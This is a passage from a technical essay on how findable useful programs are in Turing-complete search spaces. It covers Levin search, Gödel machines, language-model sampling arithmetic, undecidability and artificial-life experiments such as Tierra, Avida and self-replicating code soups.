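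**New things to find.** A fixed set of 50 coding tasks allows at most 50 successive improvements in the number of tasks solved, however many programs there are to try. Zhang and colleagues list their fixed tasks among the limitations of *Hyperagents*, along with the fixed rules for evaluating agents and, in the main experiments, for selecting parents. They say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". This seems right, and it is more cautious than their remark elsewhere that the system "is not constrained by its initial implementation".

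### Why code is still a good search space

The argument gives a good reason to search in code. No amount of computing power will find a design that the search space excludes. If the space includes the design, more computing power or a better language model may help the search find it.

Many earlier methods exclude designs in this way. Hu and colleagues give the example of PromptBreeder, which changes only the text of an agent's prompts. If the agent answers each question in a single step, PromptBreeder can reword the prompt for that step but cannot add a second step to check the answer. Other methods represent an agent as a graph of calls to a language model and search for the best connections between them. These methods can change the order of the calls, but they usually leave many other parts, such as the use of tools, fixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the search in code beat a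 method that optimised only prompts on all four benchmarks they used for this comparison, though by under three points on two of them.

*ADIAS* (2026) describes the same trade-off among newer systems. A restricted space makes changes easier to control, but the search can't add a new module when a task requires an ability that the initial agent lacks. Full access to the code makes better agents possible but harder to find, because useful designs may be "extremely sparse" among all possible program changes. With a small budget, a restricted space that contains a decent design may well produce the better agent. *ADIAS* keeps the full code space and uses knowledge about the task to steer the proposer towards mechanisms that are likely to help.

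Turing-completeness may not be what makes code attractive. Turing machines are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. One with only fifteen internal states and two symbols can carry out any computation, given a suitable string of 0s and 1s on its tape. A search over those strings would have the same claim to completeness as a search over Python programs, but nobody would expect a language model to make much progress by editing them.

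Hu and colleagues also chose code because language models have seen a great deal of it in training and write it well, people can read the results, and a search can build on existing software. These are reasons to expect that useful programs will be easier to find in Python, but none of them follows from Turing-completeness.

### Proofs about transformers and agents

Related proofs concern the language models themselves. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is Turing-complete without any external memory. This does not by itself show that a language model can work out anything a computer can.

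Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that in many such proofs, the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or the numerical precision grows with the length of the input. This amounts to using a different, larger model for each longer problem, whereas a deployed model has a fixed window and precision.

For a fixed model, the result can be the opposite. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length. In the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on, every extra "+1" changes the answer, but rounding errors eventually prevent the model from telling the longer sums apart, even if it writes out intermediate steps.

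An external memory removes this limit. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected a frozen Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a memory and had it simulate the fifteen-state machine described above. A simple loop does the following:

1. Fetch the current prompt from memory and insert the symbol at the current position on the tape.
2. Send the prompt to the model.
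3. Read from the model's answer which symbol to write, which way to move and which prompt comes next.
4. Update the memory, and repeat until the next instruction is to halt.

In state A with a 0 on the tape, for instance, the model has to output instructions to keep the 0, move one step right and use the prompt for state B next. Fifteen states and two symbols give thirty combinations, so checking a finite set of answers is enough to show that the simulation is exact. With unlimited external memory, the system can then run any algorithm. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that even the external memory is unnecessary.

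Schuurmans wrote the prompts by hand, and someone would also have to write the algorithm on the tape. Qiao and colleagues' positive result likewise requires a known algorithm. They prove that for any Turing machine one can construct an agent that computes the same thing, using transformers to choose and carry out each step and a memory to hold the intermediate results. The construction begins with the machine's table of rules, but the whole difficulty of a search is finding something like that table.

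Trained models also fall short of the constructed ones. Qiao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations, once in a single response and once as an agent that did one operation at a time. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher. But in the error breakdown they give for GLM4.5-air, the agent still got 216 of the 1,300 expressions wrong, compared with 352 when the model answered in a single response.

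What an agent can compute depends heavily on how it manages its text. Cui and colleagues show that an agent that keeps replacing its earlier text with a short summary can use only a fixed amount of memory, however long the problem. But if the agent can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the language model is, so we cannot use Turing-completeness to tell a good proposer from a useless one.

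These results can still matter in practice, because a more limited type of agent may need far more steps to do the same job. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) shows that several common designs, which split a task into subtasks and return to the parent task when each is done, are not Turing-complete if their context is finite. Adding a suitable way to look up earlier results restores Turing-completeness and can save an exponential amount of work. One example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. An agent that looks up earlier results computes only 30 values to reach the thirtieth number, while an agent that keeps splitting each number into its two predecessors without the lookup needs about 1.7 million calculations. A search that can add such a memory to its agents could therefore evaluate some designs that would otherwise take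 too long to run, but the proposer would still have to come up with them.

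## From expressible to findable: what theory guarantees

How hard a program is to find depends first on how many other programs there are. There are $2^L$ programs of $L$ bits, so each extra bit doubles the number. A computer that had tested a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would have tried about $4 \times 10^{26}$, or roughly $2^{88}$. At eight bits per character, 88 bits is eleven characters, the length of the line "import math". Python rejects most strings, but the number of valid programs also grows exponentially with length.

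### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that is certain to find a program that solves a given problem, as long as one exists and a computer can check the solution. Because some programs run forever, the method divides the running time among all programs instead of finishing one before starting the next. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version in which phase $i$ runs every program $p$ shorter than $i$ bits for $2^i \cdot 2^{-l(p)}$ steps, where $l(p)$ is the program's length in bits. In phase 10, a program of 3 bits gets 128 steps and a program of 8 bits gets 4. If no output passes the check, the next phase doubles each program's number of steps.

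The cost is easy to work out. A program of $l$ bits that needs $t$ steps, including the check, has enough time once $2^i \ge 2^l t$. All the programs in phase $i$ together use at most $2^i$ steps (provided no program is the beginning of another), and all the earlier phases together use less than that. The whole search therefore takes at most about

$$4 \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t$$

steps. For a program that needs 1,000 steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second, and ignoring the factor of 4, this gives:

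| Length of the program | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $10^9$ | 1 second |
| 50 bits | $10^{18}$ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | $10^{33}$ | 40 quadrillion years |

Levin search is still optimal in one sense. If some unknown algorithm is the fastest for a problem that comes in all sizes, such as factoring ever larger numbers, Levin search takes at most a constant multiple of that algorithm's time, because the factor $2^l$ depends on the algorithm's length and not on the size of the number. But a program of 500 bits, or about 62 characters, already makes that factor $2^{500}$. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite." He writes that constants beyond $2^{500}$ make no sense in this universe, and he regards the method as an academic exercise.

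Marcus Hutter later reduced the constant factor to less than 5. His algorithm also searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and spends most of its time on the program with the best proven speed. However, the proof search adds a fixed amount of running time, which may again be huge.

Levin search in a Turing-complete language will succeed "given sufficient compute", but hardly anyone would use it to write software. A guarantee of eventual success is therefore of very little use without a bound on the compute required.

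### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out what a program would need in order to improve its own search with certainty. A Gödel machine starts with one routine that works on its task and another that searches for proofs. Its code also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its initial program and the utility it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Once it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

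Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof shows that the machine should not wait for one. The machine therefore cannot get stuck by accepting a small improvement too early. This holds only relative to the axioms. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

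The larger obstacle is the time needed to find the first proof. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher is a form of Levin search over *proof techniques*, programs that output proofs. If a technique $w$ has initial probability $P(w)$ and needs $f$ steps to produce a proof, the search takes on the order of $f/P(w)$ steps to find that proof. With 64 possible instructions, all equally likely, a technique of only 50 instructions has probability $64^{-50} = 2^{-300}$. The machine could replace its slow proof searcher with a better one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the replacement.

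Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that when a learning system is complex, it is hard in practice to model a change to it and prove that the change helps. If the change is a new prompt for a coding agent, for example, a proof that it helps would have to derive from axioms how a network with billions of weights will respond to the prompt on unseen tasks.

Later systems mostly do not require a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark instead, and Wu and colleagues use a statistical test. They limit the probability of ever adopting a change that does not help to $\delta$, say 5%, and allow the $k$-th test an error probability of $\delta/[k(k+1)]$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, however many tests are run.

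The test needs a lot of data. If a change raises the success rate by ten percentage points, their formula implies that about 2,400 test cases are enough for a 90% chance of adopting it at the first test. For a change that raises it by one percentage point, about 236,000 are enough. Other tests may need fewer. But skipping the test is risky. In one simulation, Wu and colleagues adopted every change to a numerical method that looked better on eight sampled problems. After 40 rounds, 76.5% of the runs had adopted at least one change that was no improvement.

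Even a perfect test can only accept or reject the candidates the proposer supplies. Wu and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee the search will find any improvements. The method also requires that the system be unable to rewrite the test, whereas the original Gödel machine could rewrite everything.

### Sampling from a language model

Levin search treats all programs of the same length alike, but a language model gives much more probability to strings that look like sensible code. Suppose that the acceptable programs have total probability $q$ each time the model answers a certain prompt, and that the draws are independent. The first success then comes at draw $n$ with probability $(1-q)^{n-1}q$, so the expected number of draws is

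$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n(1-q)^{n-1}q = \frac{1}{q}.$$

When the probability $q$ that a draw succeeds is small, $1/q$ independent draws have only about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about $3/q$ draws. This $1/q$ scaling resembles Levin's bound, whose factor $2^l$ is one divided by $2^{-l}$, the probability his method assigns to a program of $l$ bits. A language model replaces that probability with a better-informed one.

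To get from tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time) to $q$, it helps to measure surprise in bits. A token to which the model gave probability $x$ has a surprise of $-\log_2 x$ bits, so a token with probability one half has a surprise of one bit. The probability of a whole program is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the surprises therefore add up. If only one exact text of 300 tokens will do, the expected number of draws is:

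| Average surprise per token | Equivalent token probability | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | $2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$ |
| 0.5 bits | 71% | $2^{150} \approx 10^{45}$ |
| 0.1 bits | 93% | $2^{30} \approx 1$ billion |
| 0.05 bits | 97% | $2^{15} \approx 33{,}000$ |

The same program can thus be out of reach for one model and cheap for another.

OpenAI has published such measurements for its base models (models before any training to follow instructions) on code they had not seen. The measurements are in log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the next token. Dividing by 0.69 converts it to bits. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for a recent model, or 1.43 and 1.10 bits per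 token. If both figures count the same tokens, a typical passage of 300 tokens is about $2^{100}$ times more probable under the recent model than under GPT-3.5. Even so, the recent model would need about $2^{329}$ draws to reproduce the passage word for word.

A search does not have to reproduce any particular text. Much of the surprise in a program comes from variable names, comments and the order of statements, which often make no difference to whether it works. If only 15 of the 300 bits concern choices that matter, then $q$ is about $2^{-15}$, and 33,000 draws are enough on average. Including the parent program in the prompt also helps, because the model can then copy most of the code with almost no surprise, and only the edit adds many bits.

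A model with more knowledge of the task would give the right choices a higher probability, so the search would need fewer draws. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves a limit on this reduction. Under narrow conditions, each bit of structural knowledge built into a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to test. The conditions are that the search gets information about candidates only from their scores, exactly one program is correct, and a partly correct program gets no credit. A language model also uses the task description, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

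Reading the problem can greatly reduce the number of tries a search needs. In one of Silva's problems, a program has $k$ unknown settings that together encode a hidden binary number. A search that uses only scores needs $(2^k+1)/2$ tries on average, or about 524,000 for $k=20$. But a little arithmetic on the first number in the target sequence reveals all the settings.

### Probabilities of exactly zero

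In principle, a language model gives every token a positive probability at each step, so sampling from it could produce any program that fits in its answer. But many systems sample only from the most likely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps a fixed number of them, such as 40. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, such as 0.95. All other tokens get a probability of exactly zero.

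There is good reason to truncate unlikely tokens. Suppose they have a combined 2% chance of being sampled at each position, and most of them would break the code. Without truncation, only about one in 430 programs of 300 tokens each would avoid them all.

Truncated sampling excludes a whole program if it excludes any token the program needs. Suppose a good program needs a token with probability 0.001, while the ten most likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.95. Under ordinary sampling, needing this token reduces the program's probability by a factor of a thousand. Under top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$, the program will never appear from that prompt, whatever the budget. A limit on answer length likewise excludes every program too long to fit.

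A search may still find a program that has zero probability under one prompt. A different parent program may make a token likely that the first prompt ruled out, and a series of edits can build a program longer than any single answer. Whether some series of prompts leads to a given program depends on the model and the outer loop, and is hard to establish in general.

### The arithmetic of stepping stones

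Suppose the program we want differs from the starting program by five changes, and the model makes the right next change with probability 1/1000 per draw. If all five have to appear in the same draw, and their probabilities multiply, the search needs $1000^5 = 10^{15}$ draws on average. If the search can keep each change as it appears, it needs about $5 \times 1000 = 5{,}000$. At a tenth of a cent per draw, keeping each change reduces the cost from a trillion dollars to five dollars.

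Most of the reduction in draws depends on the evaluator. If the third change helps only in combination with the fourth, and the loop discards any program that does not beat its parent, both changes must come in the same draw. The probability of that is one in a million, so the total rises from 5,000 draws to 1,003,000. An archive that also keeps programs without a better score can let the two changes come separately, but finding the fourth then takes more draws than it would if every parent had the third. If the archive contains 100 programs, parents are chosen at random, and only one program has the third change, the fourth takes 100,000 draws.

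Silva calculates how the cost changes with the amount of partial credit. A program has $k$ unknown settings with two options each, and the score rises only when a whole block of $\kappa$ settings is right. The best possible search by score then needs on average

$$1 + \frac{k}{\kappa} \cdot \frac{2^{\kappa}-1}{2}$$

tries. There are $k/\kappa$ blocks, and each causes $(2^\kappa-1)/2$ failures on average before the search gets it right. For 20 settings:

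| Settings that must be right together | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 524,000 |

Every row has the same number of possible programs, just over a million. The rows differ in how much the score reveals about a partly correct program. A search whose evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail" belongs in the bottom row, unless the search gets information another way, such as from error messages.

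A solution to an easier problem can also serve as a stepping stone. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver extends Levin search to a sequence of tasks. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and the other half on new ones, so an unhelpful earlier solution can slow it down only by a small factor. Schmidhuber first had it find a program that writes any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer of the early 2000s. Within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and solved it for up to 30 disks (over a billion moves). Reusing the earlier program made the search about 1,000 times faster. But Schmidhuber chose the easier task himself, knowing that both tasks need recursion, in which a program calls itself.

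### What an evaluator cannot decide

An evaluator has to deal with programs that never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever halt. If such a program existed, we could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will halt. The second program would then loop forever if the answer is "halts" and stop if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

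In practice an evaluator uses a time limit, and any limit rejects some programs that would have finished. We also can't calculate a safe limit from a program's length. Let $BB(n)$, the *busy beaver* function, be the longest time that any halting program of at most $n$ bits runs. If a computer could calculate $BB(n)$, or any number above it, for every $n$, it could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. It would only have to run each program for that long and conclude that any unfinished program never halts. Levin search avoids choosing a limit by raising it forever, which is partly why it is so slow.

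Rice's theorem extends undecidability from halting to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Sorting correctly is one such property. From any program $P$, we can build a new program that first runs $P$ and then sorts its input. The new program sorts correctly exactly when $P$ halts, so a perfect checker for sorting programs would also solve the halting problem.

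Rice's theorem is less damaging than it may seem, because it rules out only a single checker that works for all programs. It is often possible to prove that a particular program is correct, and an evaluator could accept only programs that come with a proof. In circle packing, the evaluator checks a finite list of circles, so what the program would do in other cases doesn't matter. Schmidhuber similarly argues in *Gödel Machines* that the theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas an actual machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

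Most evaluators rely on tests, and a search that needs more draws also needs a stricter evaluator, because more wrong programs get a chance to pass. Suppose a wrong program fails on 1% of random inputs. It will pass 300 independent random tests about 5% of the time. If a search produces 33,000 such programs, about 1,600 of them will pass. Reducing the expected number of false passes below one takes more than 1,000 tests.

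Giving up Turing-completeness would remove some of these problems, but it would not make programs easy to find. Every program halts in the simply typed lambda calculus, a small programming language. Yet *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that deciding whether the language contains any program of a given type is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case.

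### No free lunch

Under the no-free-lunch theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, all search methods that never test a candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible ways of scoring a finite set of candidates. Suppose two programs, A and B, can each score 0 or 1. There are four possible ways of scoring them. A search that starts with A finds a 1 on the first try under two of the four, and so does a search that starts with B.

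The average includes a vast number of evaluators that nobody would write. Most of them assign effectively random scores, so a program's score does not help predict the score of a slightly edited version. A language model has no advantage over random guessing on these evaluators. But real evaluators tend to give related programs related scores and to reward techniques that have worked elsewhere. The theorem does not rule out that language models beat random search on such problems, or that a single method could be best on all the problems people care about.

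*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to argue for letting a coding agent choose its own search strategy during a run. The theorem does not favor this over a fixed strategy, because an agent that changes strategy is itself a search method and does no better on average over all evaluators. Letting the agent choose may well be a good idea, but the theorem implies that any advantage has to come from a match between the search and the problem, which a Turing-complete search space does not provide.

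### Undecidability as a condition for open-endedness

So far, undecidability has been a nuisance. On one definition, however, open-ended evolution is impossible without it. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, consider systems that follow a fixed, computable rule from a fixed starting state. Call the state at time $t$ $M_t$, and let $C$ be some measure of complexity. The system is open-ended if for every time $t$ there is another time $t'$ with

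$$C(M_t) < C(M_{t'}).$$

If $C$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the state, this condition is very weak. Only finitely many states have programs below any given length, so any system that produces infinitely many different states meets the condition, including one that prints every string in order.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore define *strong* open-ended evolution, in which complexity must also not fall back by much. For any earlier state $n_i$ and later state $n_j$ in the sequence,

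$$C(n_i) \le C(n_j) + \gamma(j),$$

where the permitted drop $\gamma$ has to grow more slowly than the complexity itself. They also use measures that count random strings as simple. One of them is *sophistication*. It splits a short description of a string into a program that captures the string's structure and data that supply the rest, and counts only the length of the program. A long record of coin tosses has almost no sophistication, since nearly all of its description is data.

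One theorem concerns a system that repeatedly adapts to a changing environment. The system is adapted at a given time if a short program can compute the environment from the system's state. Let $\delta_i$ be the time of the $i$-th adaptation. If the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, then no algorithm can compute $\delta_i$ from $i$, and an algorithm can identify only finitely many of the adaptations.

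The proof starts by supposing that a fixed program could compute $\delta_i$ from $i$. The program and $i$ would then together describe the time, and hence the state. Infinitely many values of $i$ are random and so count as data. The structure in the corresponding states comes from the same fixed program, so their sophistication hardly grows, and complexity repeatedly drops back.

By this definition, a system is not expressive enough if an algorithm can predict all its adaptations. But expressive power alone does not make a system strongly open-ended. A program that prints every string is easy to write in a Turing-complete language, yet it is not strongly open-ended because simple strings keep appearing among the complex ones.

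The same reasoning applies to program search. A search loop with a fixed random seed, a frozen model and a computable evaluator is itself an algorithm that lists the programs it accepts. If the loop accepted infinitely many different programs, their sophistication would keep falling back too, so the sequence could not be strongly open-ended. This result applies only to an infinite run with unlimited memory, and it can't be used to predict when an actual search would stop producing interesting programs.

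Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give only one example of a strongly open-ended system, adapted from a model by Gregory Chaitin. Its digital organisms are programs that compute ever larger numbers and so approach the busy beaver function. To choose the next organism, the system must determine which mutated programs halt, so no computer can run it.

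## Turing-complete worlds in artificial life

Chaitin's model can't run on a computer, but artificial-life researchers have built many worlds of self-copying programs that can. Several of these worlds are Turing-complete if one ignores their memory limits, so they show how much universal computation contributes to open-ended evolution. Most of them are much older than language models that write code.

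### Core War, Coreworld and Tierra

Core War is a 1984 programming game in which each player writes a short program, called a "warrior", in an assembly-like language called Redcode. A simulator loads the warriors into a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells with one instruction each, and runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. The memory does not separate code from data, so a warrior can read, overwrite or execute any cell. A process that executes a DAT instruction dies, and the last warrior still running wins. One simple strategy is to scatter DATs through the memory in the hope that the opponent executes one. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Core War is Turing-complete and could therefore, in principle, support an open-ended arms race.

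Coreworld, a simulation that Steen Rasmussen and colleagues described in 1990, adapted the game Core War to run without players. Many programs run in parallel in a shared memory, and each instruction uses some of the energy available nearby. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports that replicators made of only two instructions, MOV (which copies an instruction) and SPL (which starts a new process), often took over. When Rasmussen's group planted a working, more complex replicator, it failed to spread and its own copying errors eventually drove it extinct.

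*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes ordinary machine code as brittle, because almost any random change breaks a program. Ray's world, Tierra, runs on a virtual computer with a language designed to make programs less brittle. The language has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number, whereas Redcode's ten or so operations make some $10^{11}$ different instructions when combined with all their possible operands. To jump, a Tierra program gives a short pattern such as 0001, and the system looks for the nearest copy of the complementary pattern, 1110. Each program, or "creature", can write only to its own block of memory, but it can read and execute the code of others.

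Ray also made an early version of the Turing-completeness argument, 28 years before Clune's. He wrote that instruction sets similar to Tierra's can perform universal computation, and that this suggests evolving machine code "should be able to generate any level of complexity".

A run starts with one hand-written creature of 80 instructions in a memory that holds 60,000. The creature measures its own length, requests a free block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time and divides. The system then gives the daughter its own processor. The system also flips random bits, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Once the memory is 80% full, it starts to remove creatures, beginning with the oldest and those that cause the most errors. Creatures that copy themselves efficiently leave more descendants, though nothing scores them.

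A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation changes the third digit of the first pattern, the creature measures its length as 45 instructions and produces a daughter without a copying routine. The daughter cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls the missing routine, the system searches the surrounding memory for it. If a normal creature is close enough, the daughter uses that creature's routine to copy itself. When hosts become scarce, most parasites die because they cannot find one, and the hosts recover.

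Later creatures exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs the copying routine of one of these "hyper-parasites", the routine keeps control and overwrites the location and size stored in the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. In Ray's runs the hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Some descendants of the hyper-parasites could replicate only next to their own kind. Cheaters of just 27 instructions exploited these by settling between two neighbours and capturing the processor as control passed from one to the other. All these strategies evolved from an ancestor that Ray had designed only to replicate.

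### How the novelty ran down

Ray called this open-ended evolution, but his longest runs showed a plateau. Creatures about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million executed instructions, communities of creatures 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them. Ray had not seen those communities shift to a clearly different size range, though two of them died out.

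Longer creatures need not be more complex. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured how many of a creature's instructions matter to its behaviour. There are $32^{\ell}$ possible genomes of $\ell$ instructions. If $\omega$ of them behave in the same way as a given creature, then its complexity, counted in instructions, is roughly

$$C = \ell - \log_{32}\omega.$$

For instance, a creature of 80 instructions with $32^{20}$ equivalents has a complexity of 60. Standish ran contests between every pair of creatures and compared the results to decide which ones behave alike.

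In a Tierra run of 6 billion executed instructions, genomes grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but their complexity did not rise. The ancestor scored about 70, while a creature of 397 instructions from the second half of the run scored about 34. None of the 26 types in Standish's table scored higher than the ancestor. He allows that complexity might take longer to build up. Low complexity also does not rule out novelty, since the first parasites were new even though they were simpler than their hosts. But Standish reports that both Tierra and its successor Avida produced a rich diversity at first and then petered out, probably because the creatures soon exhausted the possibilities of their simple environment.

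Avida provides some evidence for this explanation. Its creatures also descend from a hand-written replicator, but each has a private memory and can earn extra processor time by doing calculations that the experimenters have chosen. When Chris Adami and colleagues rewarded a series of arithmetic operations, the creatures became more complex. The limit seems to have been the lack of anything useful to compute, at least until the experimenters' list of calculations ran out.

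A world can also stop producing new kinds of creature without losing the ones it has. In *Evolved digital ecosystems*, Olson (2013) followed communities in Avida for thousands of generations and found them remarkably stable, with no significant loss of diversity. An observer who has learned what lives in such a community may have little left to discover.

### Taylor's five requirements

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, observes that most evolving worlds soon settle into a "quasi-stable state" with no further major innovations. He proposes five requirements for avoiding this:

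| Requirement | Does it concern expressive power? |
|---|---|
| Individuals that reproduce robustly | No |
| A medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions | Yes |
| Individuals that can produce offspring more complex than themselves | Yes, in part |
| Mutations that often lead to other viable individuals | No |
| A continued drive to evolve | No |

Turing-completeness helps most with the medium, but Taylor thinks it is a mistake to consider only information processing. Some of the most important steps in biological evolution were new senses and new ways of acting on the world. A program in Tierra can compute a great deal, but it has very little to sense or act on except other programs.

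The requirement about complex offspring goes back to John von Neumann, who designed a self-reproducing machine in the 1940s. Its offspring can be more complex than the parent because the parent uses its inherited description twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as data to copy into it. Tierra's creatures also meet this requirement, but the virtual processor that interprets their code is fixed, so it cannot evolve.

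The other requirements can conflict. In Core War, any warrior can overwrite any other, which makes it hard for anything to survive long enough to evolve. Tierra and Avida solve this with write protection, but Taylor notes that this leaves the programs relatively isolated. They have fewer ways to affect each other, and evolving neighbours are one of the main pressures on a population to keep changing.

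Expressive power may still be necessary, since the theorem by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues shows that one strong form of open-endedness requires undecidability. But most of the requirements listed by Taylor, and by Soros and Stanley, concern other properties. Taylor believes that his five requirements are jointly sufficient, but he knew of no artificial world that could confirm this, since none had evolved in such an interesting way that its researcher was unwilling to switch it off.

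### Growth in the Immigration Game

Turney (2020), in *Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution in Immigration Games*, tested whether a world has to be Turing-complete. He used variants of the Game of Life, which is a Turing-complete cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once according to their neighbours' states. In the Game of Life, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are.

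The Immigration Game turns the Game of Life into a contest between two players. One places a pattern of red cells and the other a pattern of blue cells, and each new cell takes the colour of the majority of its live neighbours. A player's score is the increase in live cells of their colour, or zero if the number has fallen. Turney's program Model-T evolves a population of 100 starting patterns through such contests for 50 generations. In earlier work, Model-T had seemed to show open-ended evolution, and Turney had conjectured that Turing-completeness was the reason.

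He therefore ran Model-T with 39 rules for birth and survival. Thirteen were known to be Turing-complete, thirteen were chosen at random from all 8,192 rules that suit the game, and thirteen were chosen at random from those under which patterns can both grow and shrink. To track progress, he measured how often the evolved patterns beat random patterns of the same size and density. He classed a run as "open" if this percentage rose steadily throughout, as "closed" if it rose and then levelled off, and as showing no evolution if it stayed at 50%.

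| Rules | Open | Closed | No evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be Turing-complete | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Random, can grow and shrink | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Turney concluded that Turing-completeness is sufficient but not necessary for open-ended evolution in these games, and dropped his conjecture. A simpler property, growth, predicted all 39 results. He ran each rule for 200 steps from 1,000 random patterns and counted how often the number of live cells rose by more than a quarter. The rules that showed any such growth were exactly the open ones.

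An "open" result is weaker evidence of continuing novelty than the word suggests, because a population counts as open if it slowly perfects one strategy for 50 generations, but as closed if it keeps producing new strategies of equal strength. The percentage of games won also can't rise above 100, although Turney suggests making the opponents harder as the population improves. He classified three rules as open although their patterns won only 50 to 52% of games, because the patterns visibly competed and he expected progress in longer runs.

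The game rewards growth, so it is not surprising that evolution needs it. Turney had expected evolution to need some complexity in the rule as well, but apparently it did not. This is not certain, because nobody has proved that the 16 other open rules are *not* Turing-complete. The best candidates for open rules that are not Turing-complete are probably those under which one live neighbour is enough for a birth. Every pattern then expands forever, and Turing-completeness seems to require that patterns can shrink too. Five such rules were open, but they include the three that barely beat random patterns.

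### Replicators from random code

Ray and the designers of Avida wrote the first replicator themselves, while Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random bytes. Their main language, BFF, has ten instructions, including ones that move two pointers, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and loop. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes. In each epoch, the system joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program that can rewrite itself, and splits the result back into two programs. The system doesn't score the programs, and nothing in it is designed to copy whole programs.

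In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Most of these replicators came from programs rewriting themselves and each other, rather than from the initial random soup or from random mutation. When the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs, replicators had taken over in only three. A hand-written replicator planted in the soup took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. If replicators that arise by chance spread about as well, only one or two soups in a hundred contain one at the start. Replicators also arose about as often without random mutation as with it.

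The results varied widely between languages:

| Language | Set-up | Did replicators arise? |
|---|---|---|
| BFF | Random pairs of 64-byte programs | In 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs |
| A variant of Forth | Random pairs of 64-byte programs | In almost all runs within 1,000 epochs |
| Z80 machine code | Neighbouring 16-byte programs on a grid | Yes, in several waves |
| 8080 machine code | One long shared memory | Yes, always two repeated bytes |
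| SUBLEQ | Random pairs of programs | Never |

SUBLEQ is Turing-complete with only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. It can express replicators, and when the researchers planted one, its copies often took over the soup. But none arose from random code, even after billions of executions, so this report classes the replicator as expressible but not findable.

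Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that replicator length is a large part of the reason. The Forth variant has a one-byte replicator, so a random soup of 131,072 programs should contain about 512 that begin with it, and longer replicators can develop from these. The shortest replicator they managed to write in SUBLEQ is 60 bytes long. They also designed a SUBLEQ variant in which 25 bytes are enough, but no replicators arose there either. The chance of drawing a particular 25-byte string at random is $2^{-200}$. Other strings may also work, but only an enormous number of them would make much difference.

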